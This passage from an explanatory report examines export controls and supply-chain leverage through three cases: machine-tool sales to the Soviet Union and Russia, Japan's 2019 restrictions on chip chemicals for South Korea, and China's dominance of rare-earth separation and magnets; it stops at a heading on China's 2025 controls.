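A weakness of Coté's explanation is that, according to Wrubel, American officials came to believe that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, while the nine-axis machines were for aircraft carriers. The highest damage estimates are also suspect. A CIA officer who worked on the case recalled in *The Toshiba Case* (1990) that many people in the Defense Department had used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more submarine funding.

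Even Polmar expected the machines to let Soviet shipyards make high-quality propellers much faster and more cheaply. A submarine has only one or two propellers, so a navy needs very few machines to make them. Eight machines are less than 0.04 percent of today's annual high-end production. An export-control system could therefore stop almost every illegal sale and still miss the ones that matter most to a military buyer.

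### Russia's imports

Russia inherited a large Soviet machine-tool industry that had failed to keep up with computer control. Holderness and colleagues estimate that Russia imported about 80–90 percent of its machine tools from 2009 to 2019. Russian output rose from 2,945 machines in 2013 to 3,871 in 2014, but fell to 3,367 in 2015 as the sanctions over Crimea limited imports of components. Some of the best foreign machines still reached Russia. In 2018, one of its main jet-engine factories imported a German grinding machine despite being under American sanctions.

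The controls that followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were much broader. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers trade in fifty kinds of goods that Russia's arms industry needs, including CNC machine tools. Direct exports from the countries imposing the controls have practically disappeared. Russia's total imports of these goods have fallen by more than half in value, and about 75 percent of what remains comes from China. These figures miss some trade, because Russia no longer publishes its customs data and the United Arab Emirates does not report its exports by product. The figures for machine tools alone may also differ from those for the whole group.

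Ukrainian studies that cover only machine tools show the same shift. China's share of the foreign machines reaching Russia rose from 20 percent before the invasion to 62 percent at the end of 2022 and 71 percent in 2024, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025). The Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a non-governmental group, analysed customs payments from January 2023 to July 2024 and found that just over 62 percent of the machines were made in China, 8.9 percent in Taiwan and 5.5 percent in South Korea (Ukrainska Pravda's *Europe and China have sold Russia US$18 billion worth of machines* (2025)). Another of the group's reports puts China's share at 80–90 percent, perhaps because it includes machines that Chinese firms shipped but did not make.

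Re-exports to Russia have grown quickly. The Insider found that shipments of the Japanese maker Tsugami's machines to Russia via China rose about 150-fold between 2021 and 2024. C4ADS describes two common arrangements. In one, Russian distributors buy new or used machines through brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. In the other, a foreign manufacturer's Russian subsidiary keeps getting its parent's products after the parent has supposedly left Russia.

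Many of the Chinese-made machines also depend on foreign technology. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says that those sold to Russia contain controllers from Siemens, Heidenhain and Fanuc, partly because Russian engineers are used to them. The German and Japanese governments could in principle use these components as a chokepoint. But thousands of Chinese firms buy the controllers openly, and StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, thinks Siemens and Fanuc are reluctant to risk such a large market. Cutting off supply would also bring new customers to Kede and other Chinese controller makers.

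The sanctions have made Russia's imports more expensive. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that some increases in the value of China's exports to Russia were due entirely to higher prices (Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*). The price of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere.

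China may also have started to restrict the best machines. In October 2025 a Russian importer complained that he now needed a special Chinese export licence for machines accurate to 3–4 micrometres, which is about how much a one-metre steel part expands when it warms by a third of a kelvin (Charter 97 (2025)). One importer's complaint is weak evidence of a general policy, but Russia's dependence gives Beijing the opportunity to impose one.

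### Why the embargo hurt less

Russia never built a competitive industry to replace its foreign suppliers. Simola (2026), in *Revisiting Russian war-time import substitution*, finds that it still depends heavily on imports of sophisticated machinery. StateWatch judges that the controls and later EU sanctions significantly set back Russia's arms industry, yet C4ADS observed in 2024 that the industry seemed to be running at full throttle. Foreign producers still dominated manufacturing, but an embargo by most of the leading manufacturing countries raised Russia's costs without stopping its arms production.

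An embargo on machine tools takes effect slowly, partly because the tools last a long time. If they last twenty years and a factory has equal numbers of every age, then even with no replacements it loses 5 percent of them a year and still has 80 percent after four years.

Old machines also keep their resale value. A photograph in Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* shows a Tsugami built in 2001 that a Chinese company was selling more than two decades later. Officials issuing an export licence in 2001 could not have anticipated the later buyer. Officials would also have many machines to track. Russia imported more than 15,000 CNC machines between January 2021 and July 2023, and 3,160 of them cost over $100,000 each, according to figures that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished.

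Export controls are harder to maintain when several countries supply the machines, because each can lose sales to the others. Wrubel recounts how an American company, Cyril Bath, applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government first refused, then reversed its decision because France was already selling similar machines there. But Cocom rejected the sale, because France had never asked for approval of its own sales and would not admit to them. Cyril Bath lost the order even though the Soviet Union had similar presses from France.

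### Control after the sale

Manufacturers can keep some control over a machine after it leaves the factory. Several Japanese and German makers fit their best machines with relocation sensors. If someone moves the machine, the controller locks until the manufacturer or its dealer supplies a code, normally after checking the new location. Some American lawmakers want a similar location check for AI chips.

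The sensor can stop a buyer from moving a machine to a weapons plant, but not from making weapons parts at the approved address. It also offers no protection if the people with the codes, including the seller's own staff, are dishonest. According to StateWatch, a machine-tool maker's internal investigation found that former employees of three Russian entities had sold 122 units without management's approval. Older machines have no sensors, and a skilled workshop can sometimes replace a locked controller.

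Servicing also gives the supplier leverage, because spindle bearings wear out, scales get dirty and electronic parts fail. Toshiba Machine's first contract included five years of service and spare parts. When the affair became public in 1987, Norway ended all support for Kongsberg's equipment, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine for a year from servicing machines in the Soviet bloc or sending spare parts there. By then Soviet engineers had been running the machines for about three years and had presumably learned to do much of the maintenance themselves.

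Withholding replacement machines takes effect sooner when war destroys the existing ones. A strike on SKIF-M, a Russian company that makes cutting tools for aircraft factories, damaged its German, Swiss and Australian equipment. In *Vulnerabilities in Sukhoi Production*, Staykov and Watling (2025) argued that coordinated sanctions could keep SKIF-M from replacing this equipment and so disrupt the wider Russian aviation industry. They also found that the company had recently obtained a five-axis machine from Germany's Hermle and a Swiss honing machine that came through Turkey. When Euromaidan Press (2025) reported these findings in December 2025, Western governments had still not sanctioned SKIF-M.

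## Japan's 2019 restrictions on chip chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three chemicals that South Korea's chip and display makers needed: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide. Restricting chemicals can hurt chipmakers sooner than an embargo on machine tools, because they use up chemicals every day while the tools last for decades. Japan produced about 70 percent or more of the world's supply of these products, the Taipei Times reported that August. South Korea replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year, but it still depends on Japanese companies for the most advanced photoresist.

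### What the chemicals do

Photoresists are the light-sensitive films that scanners print on. In most modern ones, light releases a little acid, which changes the surrounding polymer so that a liquid developer can wash it away. EUV resist is the hardest kind to make, partly because it has to form straight edges from uneven light. An EUV photon carries fourteen times as much energy as a 193-nanometre one, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre, and chance makes that number vary by around 22 percent from one spot to the next. At the same dose of 193-nanometre light, about 290 photons land on each square nanometre, and the number varies by around 6 percent.

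Hydrogen fluoride dissolves silicon dioxide, the glassy insulator in chips, which most acids leave alone. Chipmakers clean and etch wafers with it, either as a gas or dissolved in water as hydrofluoric acid. Chemists have known how to make it since the eighteenth century, by reacting the mineral fluorite with sulphuric acid:

CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → 2HF + CaSO₄

Fluorinated polyimide is a transparent, heat-resistant plastic that matters more to displays than to chips. Manufacturers use it to protect flexible screens.

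The difficulty with hydrogen fluoride is purity, which suppliers express as a number of nines. A 5N product is 99.999 percent pure, with ten parts of impurity per million, while a 12N product has one part per trillion. A few extra parts per billion of metal can cut a factory's yield significantly, according to a Chinese chemicals executive quoted in Global Times' *China's Binzhou Group produces high-purity hydrogen fluoride, needed in advanced semiconductor manufacturing* (2026). Suppliers must remove these traces and keep them out of every pipe, tank and lorry on the way to the customer.

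### Why chipmakers avoid switching

If defects land at random on a wafer, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

For a chip of one square centimetre, 0.1 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of e^(−0.1), or 90 percent. At 0.3 defects, the yield is 74 percent. A standard wafer holds about 600 chips of this size, so the factory would lose almost 100 more chips per wafer. (Memory chips contain spare circuits that can replace some faulty ones, so their losses would be smaller.)

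The acid itself costs very little. *AI驱动半导体制造升级 巨头抢购电子级氢氟酸 部分供货商年内已涨价三成* (宋, 2026) cites an estimate that a wafer uses 2.5–3 kilograms of it. At the article's highest Chinese price, 8,750 yuan a tonne, that amount costs at most 26 yuan, or about $4, although the purest grades cost more. If each chip sells for $10, the lost chips would cost nearly $1,000 per wafer. Even if a new supplier gave its acid away, switching would lose money on average if it had more than about a one in 250 chance of raising defects this much.

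Chipmakers test and approve every new material before using it widely, and avoid changing a production recipe that works. South Korean firms had known since at least the 2011 earthquake in Japan that they relied heavily on imported materials, according to Mizuho Bank's *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響* (2023). But testing a substitute meant stopping production lines, and importing from Japan was more efficient. Japanese suppliers were reluctant to build factories in South Korea because they feared losing their technology.

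The same caution protects other Japanese materials from competition. One is the resin that fills the gaps between chips in modules with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 이 (2026), in *[ET톡]한국산 HBM, 그사이 '한 줄'은 일본산*, Korean companies offer samples of such resins, but production recipes still mostly use Japanese ones.

### Individual licences

On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced two changes, which CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) describes. From 4 July, companies needed an individual licence for each shipment of the three chemicals to South Korea, instead of a bulk licence, which generally lasts three years. They also had to tell officials who would use the chemical and for what. In August Japan removed South Korea from its "white list" of 27 countries with simplified export procedures. The removal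 mattered less than South Korea feared, because exporters with strict internal controls could still get bulk licences for nearly everything except the three chemicals.

Even for those chemicals, the controls were narrow. They covered resists for EUV, which Samsung was just starting to use, and a few new uses of polyimide, but not the resists for chips then in mass production. Hydrogen fluoride faced stricter scrutiny because it can be used to make chemical weapons.

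By 1 November, according to CISTEC, Japan had granted three licences for EUV resist, each after 30 to 40 days, and one for polyimide after about 15. The two licences for hydrogen fluoride gas had taken 50 to 90 days, and approval for liquid hydrogen fluoride was still pending.

South Korea complained to the World Trade Organization in September 2019 and took Japan off its own list of preferred countries. It also announced that it would end a military intelligence agreement with Japan, but suspended that decision in November. Japan relaxed the rules for some resists in December and approved more hydrogen fluoride exports in January 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. The dispute continued until 16 March 2023, when the two countries' leaders met in Tokyo. Japan agreed to restore bulk licences for all three chemicals,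 and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials*. In June, Japan's cabinet decided to put South Korea back on its preferred list.

### Security or retaliation

Japan's stated aim was to know where its exports ended up. Its trade ministry said that it had found "inappropriate incidents" involving exports to South Korea and that the South Koreans had not responded to requests for talks. The ministry refused to give details, but CISTEC, a Japanese non-governmental centre for export controls, suggested what it might have had in mind. In 2018 South Korean chipmakers sent their own factories in China about 4,000 of the roughly 36,800 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride they had bought from Japan, although Japan had licensed the exports on the assumption that they would be used in South Korea. South Korean authorities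 had also detected 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods, two of which involved hydrofluoric acid.

The South Korean government called the controls retaliation. In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans who had been forced to work for them during the Second World War. Japan insisted that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. *Securitizing high-technology industries* adds that South Korean courts had ordered the seizure and sale of assets belonging to Japanese companies such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

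Japanese officials may well have had genuine concerns about hydrogen fluoride, but the timing suggests that the court case also influenced their decisions, especially the decision to lift the restrictions. On 6 March 2023, ten days before Japan lifted them, South Korea announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims.

That was much closer to what Japan wanted, but the controls probably did little to bring it about. South Korea had resisted them for more than three years and changed course only under a new president, Yoon Suk-yeol, who wanted better relations with Japan anyway.

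### What happened to the trade

Economists have tried to separate the effect of the controls from other changes in trade, such as the pandemic. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of similar chemicals to South Korea. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that without the controls all these flows would have changed in parallel. In simplified form, the equation is

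ln(exports) = β × treated + fixed effects + error

"Treated" is 1 for the three chemicals when they go to South Korea and 0 for everything else. The fixed effects control for whatever affects a whole country or a whole product in a given month, along with permanent differences between trade flows. The equation has a separate β for each quarter. For hydrogen fluoride in the third quarter of 2019, β was −3.44, which is an effect of −96.8 percent (e^(−3.44) − 1), so Japan's exports of it to South Korea had almost stopped.

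Standard significance tests can mislead when so few products are restricted, so Makioka and Zhang repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending that Japan had restricted a different trade flow. The actual fall stood out from these placebo results. They also used the synthetic control method, which combines unaffected trade flows into a weighted average that tracked the restricted flow before July 2019, then compares the two afterwards. In a 2023 column about the same research, they had put the fall at 87.9 percent, so the exact figure depends on the specification, but the trade clearly collapsed.

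Customs statistics showed no such fall for photoresist or polyimide. This is weak evidence of how much South Korea needed the restricted types, because the statistics group them with many unrestricted products. EUV resist, for example, made up less than 1 percent of its category by weight.

The choice of category also changes how dependent South Korea appears to have been. Here are Japan's shares of South Korean imports by value:

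| Chemical | Broad category, 2018 | Narrower category, January 2018 to June 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 88% | 93.6% | 77.4% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | 42.8% | 7.7% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | 44.6% | 33.3% |

The broad figures come from Makioka and Zhang, and the narrower ones from Younghoon Kim's *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (2024). The 2022 shares come from the Korea International Trade Association, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, and seem to belong with the narrower series. Even the narrower categories can mix grades of different purity.

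### New suppliers with Japanese owners

After Japan's controls began in July 2019, South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan and more photoresist from Belgium. Makioka and Zhang estimate that the controls raised the value of Belgian resist imports by 947.5 percent in the first quarter. Belgium had sold South Korea only $3.9 million of resist in 2018, compared with $398 million from Japan. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that South Korea had started buying EUV resist from Belgium. EUV resist costs $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while Japanese resist of all kinds had averaged about $150.

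The Belgian supplier was a joint venture between the Belgian research centre Imec and JSR, one of the Japanese companies that dominate EUV resist. According to Kim, Samsung bought six to ten months' worth of resist from it. Japan's resist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, so some of the resist from Belgium may have been made in Japan. Samsung avoided the Japanese government's licensing by buying from Belgium, but it still depended on a Japanese company.

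Taiwanese hydrogen fluoride can also have Japanese links. 宋 notes that one Taiwanese producer, Formosa Daikin, is half-owned by Japan's Daikin and uses its purification technology.

Makioka and Zhang also estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6 percent in the third quarter of 2019, though the 2023 column put the fall at 54.7 percent. They suggest that chipmakers postponed buying machines because they might not get the chemicals to run them. That is possible, but the memory-chip market was weak in 2019, and a few expensive lithography machines can greatly change one quarter's figures.

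### Stockpiling or switching

South Korean buyers reacted differently to each of the three controls. In July 2019, their imports of Japanese photoresist rose to 92 percent above normal, imports of hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80 percent, and imports of polyimide hardly changed.

Kim explains this with a model in which a buyer can stockpile or switch suppliers. The risk of losing Japanese supplies altogether encourages stockpiling, while the extra cost and paperwork of each shipment encourage switching. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much the buyer already gets from Japan. A company that buys nearly all its resist there cannot switch quickly, so it stockpiles, whereas one with several established sources of hydrogen fluoride can order more from those outside Japan.

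Kim took the import shares from trade data and the ease of substitution from earlier research, and estimated the extra trade costs from the effects of South Korea's free-trade agreement with the United States. The perceived risk of a ban was harder to measure, so he assumed that it rose and fell with the number of news articles about the dispute, and adjusted its size until the model fitted what had happened. The model reproduced the different reactions fairly well. It also predicted that buyers would stockpile other chip materials that came mostly from Japan, in case the controls spread. Japanese suppliers quoted in the Taipei Times said that buyers did ask for early deliveries of silicon wafers and polishing slurries.

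But the model probably gives too much weight to the buyers' choices. Japan supplied almost the same share of South Korea's polyimide imports as of its hydrogen fluoride imports, yet only hydrogen fluoride shipments collapsed. Chipmakers also could not have qualified new suppliers in a few weeks. The simpler explanation for the July drop is that shipments stopped while exporters waited for licences, which took much longer for hydrogen fluoride. Kim is right that Japan never formally banned these exports, but a wait of several months has much the same effect as a temporary ban.

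### No reported halt in production

In 2018 South Korea exported more than $100 billion of chips and bought only about $67 million of hydrogen fluoride from Japan, so the potential damage was more than a thousand times the value of the trade. But no chip factory is known to have stopped for lack of the chemicals. In October 2019 South Korea's trade ministry said there were "no reports of actual damage to production", which CISTEC quoted. The ministry's statement is fairly credible because South Korea was arguing at the time that the controls were harmful. In a business survey a year after the controls began, 84 percent of firms reported no damage, according to Hyewon Kim's *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions*. Existing stocks and the weak memory market presumably gave chipmakers time to test alternatives.

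### Korean hydrogen fluoride

In August 2019 the South Korean government promised 7.8 trillion won, about $6 billion, over seven years to produce strategic materials and parts at home. The first success came from Soulbrain, which already supplied hydrogen fluoride to Samsung and SK hynix. It was building a plant to match Japanese purity when the dispute began, and officials sped up its paperwork. In January 2020 Soulbrain announced mass production of 12N liquid hydrogen fluoride, the same grade that Stella Chemifa, the leading Japanese producer, advertises. SK Materials began making hydrogen fluoride gas that June, at 5N purity.

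These dates understate how long replacement took. Soulbrain needed only six months because it already had a nearly finished plant and a relationship with the customers. A company starting from nothing would have taken much longer.

A Samsung executive told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the company wanted to keep using the Japanese materials it was accustomed to but could not ignore the government's wishes (report summarised by Kwon in *Nikkei*).

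Jeong's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* reports that by June 2022 Nikkei thought the effort was stagnating. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen 86 percent between 2018 and 2020, but then grew by 34 percent in 2021 and by another 30 percent in the first four months of 2022. This growth started from a low base, and imports in 2021 were still only about 19 percent of their 2018 level. For 2022 as a whole they fell to about 12 percent of that level, according to figures in The Asia Business Daily.

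South Korea also cut its total hydrogen fluoride imports from $160 million in 2018 to $60 million in 2024, according to SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025). But Japanese firms still dominate the supply of the gas used for the most advanced chips.

Mizuho doubted in 2023 that Japan's exports would recover even without the controls. Once a factory has qualified Korean hydrofluoric acid, its caution about switching suppliers protects the Korean supplier, as it previously protected Japanese ones. New suppliers still have to go through testing. Another Korean company, ENF Technology, delivered its first batch to SK hynix in June 2026 after passing qualification. SK hynix planned to run it for one or two weeks before using it on its main production lines, according to TMTPost's *韩国ENF Technology已向SK海力士交付首批半导体级氢氟酸*.

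Japanese producers lost sales and profit because of a policy they had not chosen. Stella Chemifa's operating profit fell 88 percent in the third quarter of 2019, and Kwon estimates that the industry lost about 6 billion yen a year in sales to South Korea.

South Korea has not become self-sufficient, though. Its producers buy about 90 percent of their anhydrous (water-free) hydrogen fluoride, the raw material for the purified acid, from China. In 2026 they had to pay much more for it. China could now threaten the same factories that Japan did, from one step further up the supply chain.

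### Advanced photoresist

South Korea has made slower progress with photoresist. Japan's share of South Korean photoresist imports fell from 93.2 percent in 2018 to 65.4 percent in 2024, but those figures include older types. In EUV resist, three Japanese companies, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical, hold a combined 97 percent of the world market, according to SemiMedia. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) cites a newspaper estimate of 95 percent.

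These companies developed alongside Japanese chipmakers such as NEC and Toshiba, which led the world in the late 1980s, and kept improving their products with foreign customers after the chipmakers declined. Tokyo Ohka says even it needs up to two years to develop a new resist.

South Korea's main challenger is Dongjin Semichem, which developed the country's first chip photoresist in 1989. Its president writes in ETNews' *[ET단상] 수출 1조달러, 반도체와 소재·부품·장비가 함께 쓴 기록* (2026) that it began mass-producing EUV resist in 2022, but the market shares suggest that the company still sells very little of it. Samsung and SK hynix had also invested in Inpria, an American company with a new type of EUV resist. The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share* reports that JSR bought Inpria in 2021.

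The Japanese companies have meanwhile moved production closer to their customers. Tokyo Ohka started making EUV resist in South Korea in 2021, and in September 2026 it completed another plant there for 101 billion won, or $73 million (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea to bolster semiconductor supply*). Resist made in South Korea does not need a Japanese export licence, so to cut off supplies again, Japan would have to restrict the ingredients that these plants import or put pressure on the companies. JSR may be the easiest to pressure, because a Japanese state-backed fund bought it in 2024.

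## China's rare-earth processing

In 2010, China stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. Japan has been paying for alternatives ever since, with more success than any other country. Yet China still supplied about 76 percent of Japan's rare-earth imports in January 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a Royal United Services Institute study (Sanderson, 2026). Many countries have rare-earth deposits, but few companies outside China can separate rare earths and turn them into magnets.

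### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metals that occur together in the same minerals. Neodymium and praseodymium go into the strongest permanent magnets, used in electric cars, wind turbines and guided missiles. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium stops these magnets from losing strength in the heat of a motor.

After mining the ore, workers crush it and concentrate the minerals. A chemical plant dissolves the concentrate and separates it into the oxides of individual elements. Other factories turn the oxides into metals, melt these into alloys, grind the alloys into powder, and press and bake the powder into "sintered" magnets. China's share of world production rises along the way:

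| Stage | China's share |
|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths (2025) | 69% |
| Mining, the four magnet metals (2024) | 60% |
| Separation and refining (2024) | 91% |
| Sintered magnets (2024) | 94% |

The first figure comes from US Geological Survey estimates (270,000 of 390,000 tonnes) and the others from *Rare earth elements* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2005 China made only about half of the world's sintered magnets. Its share of mining has fallen over the past decade, so its control would appear to be weakening if judged by mining alone.

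The IEA values the rare-earth market at about $6.4 billion a year. It estimates that full Chinese export controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, about a thousand times the market's value. The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because manufacturers would ration magnets and redesign some products.

A company can't mine only the valuable rare earths. To obtain one kilogram of dysprosium from typical bastnaesite, the main ore at the largest mines in China and California, a plant would have to process about 3,300 kilograms of mixed rare earths, including 1,600 of cerium and 1,100 of lanthanum. Lanthanum oxide sold for about $1 a kilogram in 2025, compared with $73 for neodymium oxide. Most dysprosium and terbium therefore come from certain clays in southern China and Myanmar that contain much more of these "heavy" rare earths.

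### Solvent extraction

Rare earths are difficult to separate because they are chemically similar: their ions normally carry the same charge and differ only slightly in size. The industry separates them by solvent extraction, which Cheisson and Schelter explain in *Rare earth elements* (2019), a chemistry review. A plant dissolves the concentrate in acid and stirs it together with kerosene containing an extractant, a compound that binds to metal ions. When the stirring stops, the kerosene floats to the top and carries some of the metal with it. Heavier rare earths bind slightly more strongly, so the kerosene ends up a little richer in them.

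The separation factor measures this difference. For neodymium and praseodymium, it is the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium in the kerosene divided by the same ratio in the water. With ordinary extractants it is less than 2. If it were exactly 2 and a plant started with equal amounts of the two metals, moving half the total metal into the kerosene would make the metal there only about 59 percent neodymium, compared with 41 percent in the water.

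Plants therefore connect many mixing tanks in a cascade and pump the kerosene one way and the water the other. Each stage multiplies the ratio again, so the minimum number of stages is

stages = ln(product ratio / waste ratio) / ln(separation factor)

The product ratio is the amount of neodymium per unit of praseodymium at the end where neodymium comes out, and the waste ratio is the same quantity at the other end. If both metals are to be 99.9 percent pure, the first ratio is 999 and the second is 1/999. The cascade has to change the ratio by a factor of 999 × 999, or about a million. Doubling it twenty times is just enough, since 2²⁰ is also about a million. The formula gives these results:

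| Purity of both metals | Stages at a factor of 2 | Stages at a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 20 | 34 |
| 99.999% | 33 | 57 |

These minimums apply to one pair of elements under ideal conditions, in which the liquids reach equilibrium in every tank and the plant feeds all its output back into the cascade. A plant needs more stages if it removes some of its output to sell, and real ore contains a dozen or more elements. Cheisson and Schelter write that a typical plant has hundreds of tanks.

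Operators need skill to balance the flows of ore solution, kerosene and acid through all of these tanks at once, though each tank needs far less precision than an EUV mirror. Xu Guangxian, the chemist who did most to build China's industry, told Zhu, Ye and Huang in an interview for *Rare Earth Research and Industry in China* (2014) that the leading French plant needed more than a year to settle on the best process again after it changed its ore supplier.

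### How China took the lead

American and French companies led at first. Chemists reported a powerful new extractant in 1957, and within ten years Molycorp in the United States and Rhône-Poulenc in France had built industrial processes. China had the world's largest known deposits, but in the early 1970s it could sell only concentrates and unseparated mixtures. It considered buying the French technology. Xu recalled that Rhône-Poulenc wanted a high price, the plant's entire output and the right to sell it under its own brand. The company never let outsiders see its process.

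In 1972 the Chinese military gave Xu, then at Peking University, the task of separating praseodymium from neodymium, which it wanted for lasers. He found a US Bureau of Mines report on a "push-pull" method, in which one compound holds metal in the water while another draws it into the kerosene. American officials had declassified the report because they thought the method was useless. The Americans had reached a purity of only 85 percent and concluded that the method could not work in a cascade. Xu's team discovered that it had failed because, after the first stage, the compound in the water could hold all the remaining metal, so none of it moved. The team put rare earths into the kerosene as well, which let the two liquids keep exchanging ions, and reached a purity of 99.9 percent.

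Xu then worked out a general theory of cascades. An earlier theory gave the number of stages but not the flow rates, which chemists had to find by shaking hundreds of glass funnels, sometimes for months. Xu derived more than a hundred formulas for the missing quantities. In 1975 a factory in Baotou used an 80-stage cascade to produce lanthanum, praseodymium and neodymium oxides at the same time, all at least 99.5 percent pure. In 1986 a Shanghai factory went from a computer simulation to full production without a pilot plant. A former student of Xu's said designing a whole process now took no more than a week, according to Xin (2009), in *XU Guangxian*, a profile in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

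The theory spread quickly within China. In 1976 Xu taught it to about a hundred engineers in a month-long course, and in the 1990s new factories hired chief engineers away from the older ones. More than a hundred separation plants opened. They could process about 150,000 tonnes a year when the world needed only 100,000, so they undercut each other. Xin reports that prices of pure rare earths fell by about 70 percent and profit margins dropped to as little as 1 percent.

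The know-how also spread abroad. Xu explained the push-pull method to French chemists at a conference in Belgium in 1980. He later complained that Rhodia, Rhône-Poulenc's successor, had got Chinese separation technology for free through a joint venture, and that Japan could easily do the same. If he was right, ignorance of the method cannot explain why foreign producers fell behind. A more obvious explanation is that they could not make money at Chinese prices.

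Lax environmental rules helped keep those prices low. Rare-earth ores often contain radioactive thorium, and separation plants use large amounts of acid and ammonia. According to Cheisson and Schelter, making a tonne of rare-earth oxides used to take seven tonnes of ammonia, though better processes have cut this to about one. Miners extract rare earths from clay by pumping chemicals into the hillside, which can poison the groundwater. Molycorp's Mountain Pass mine in California spilled radioactive waste water in the 1990s. The company stopped separating rare earths there in 1998 and stopped mining in 2002, when it faced tighter regulation and Chinese competition.

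Researchers at Sumitomo Special Metals in Japan and at General Motors independently invented the neodymium magnet in the early 1980s. In 1995 General Motors sold its magnet business to a group that included Chinese state-linked companies, and over the following decade magnet production also moved to China.

### Quotas, taxes and bans

Because a hundred plants were competing on price, China had little leverage over prices even though it dominated world production. Xu complained about this and wrote to Premier Wen Jiabao in 2005 and 2006, and the government announced that it would limit production. It then merged the industry into six state-backed groups, and later into two. Since 2024, only China Northern Rare Earth and China Rare Earth Group have received quotas for mining and separation.

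China's rare-earth quotas influence prices worldwide. The government raised the mining quota to 255,000 tonnes in 2023 and 270,000 in 2024, which Sanderson thinks held down prices and hurt projects outside China. In 2025 it began counting imported ore toward the quota, and it has not published that year's figure. Anyone building a competing plant has to commit money for years, during which Chinese officials can change the price of what the plant will sell. Officials don't need to use this power often, because lenders know they have it.

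Taxes give Chinese magnet makers another advantage. Chinese rare-earth prices include 13 percent value-added tax. If a magnet maker in China pays $113 for metal, $13 is tax, which it can get back when it exports the magnets. A Japanese magnet maker pays the full $113 because exporters of metals and oxides get no refund. The metal therefore costs it 13 percent more, or as much as 20 percent more by an estimate from the Australian producer Lynas. This encourages foreign magnet makers to move to China, and some did in the 2010s.

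China has restricted exports of processing technology since at least 2002. In December 2023 it banned exports of the technology for extracting and separating rare earths, along with some methods of making metals, alloys and magnets. Constantine Karayannopoulos, former head of a company that separates rare earths in Estonia, said the ban "just formalises what everyone knew to be the case" (Cyprus Mail).

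Competitors probably lack experts, practical knowledge and equipment more than they lack documents. *China strikes at West's softest rare earths spot* (Mak, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States, Europe and Japan together have "a couple of dozen" experts in separation and refining, while China has thousands. Chinese officials have reportedly begun listing China's experts to stop them from taking secrets abroad. According to the IEA, companies outside China also lack equilibrium data for separation and practical knowledge of how to make magnets to industrial specifications. Few suppliers outside China make the necessary machines, and delivery can take several years.

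### The embargo of 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain, and rare-earth shipments from China stopped. China never acknowledged an embargo. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports of the stoppage, but shipments did not resume until November, so it is unclear how much the embargo influenced his release.

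The price of dysprosium oxide rose 26-fold, from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011. The embargo caused only part of this rise. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries by about 40 percent in 2010, and worried buyers built up stocks. The price then fell by roughly nine-tenths from its peak within about five years. The United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against the export quotas at the World Trade Organization in 2014.

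Eugene Gholz, an American political scientist, examined the episode in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security*, a 2014 report for the Council on Foreign Relations. He argued that China had looked about as powerful as a supplier can, yet soon lost most of its leverage. Mines outside China were already under development. Chinese exporters evaded the quotas by smuggling or by selling alloys the rules did not cover. Oil refiners used less lanthanum in their catalysts, and magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. He thought governments should be wary of panicking over such dependence.

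Gholz was largely right about the short-term shock. The IEA says Japan's rare-earth demand is now 30 percent lower than in 2010, which it credits to government policies coordinated with industry. But high prices had attracted new competitors, and when prices collapsed, some of them failed before they could build a full supply chain. Molycorp, which had reopened Mountain Pass at great expense, went bankrupt in 2015. MP Materials later revived the mine but sent its concentrate to China for processing. China's position in magnets, which Gholz's account of the mining market did not capture well, kept getting stronger.

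### The controls of 2025

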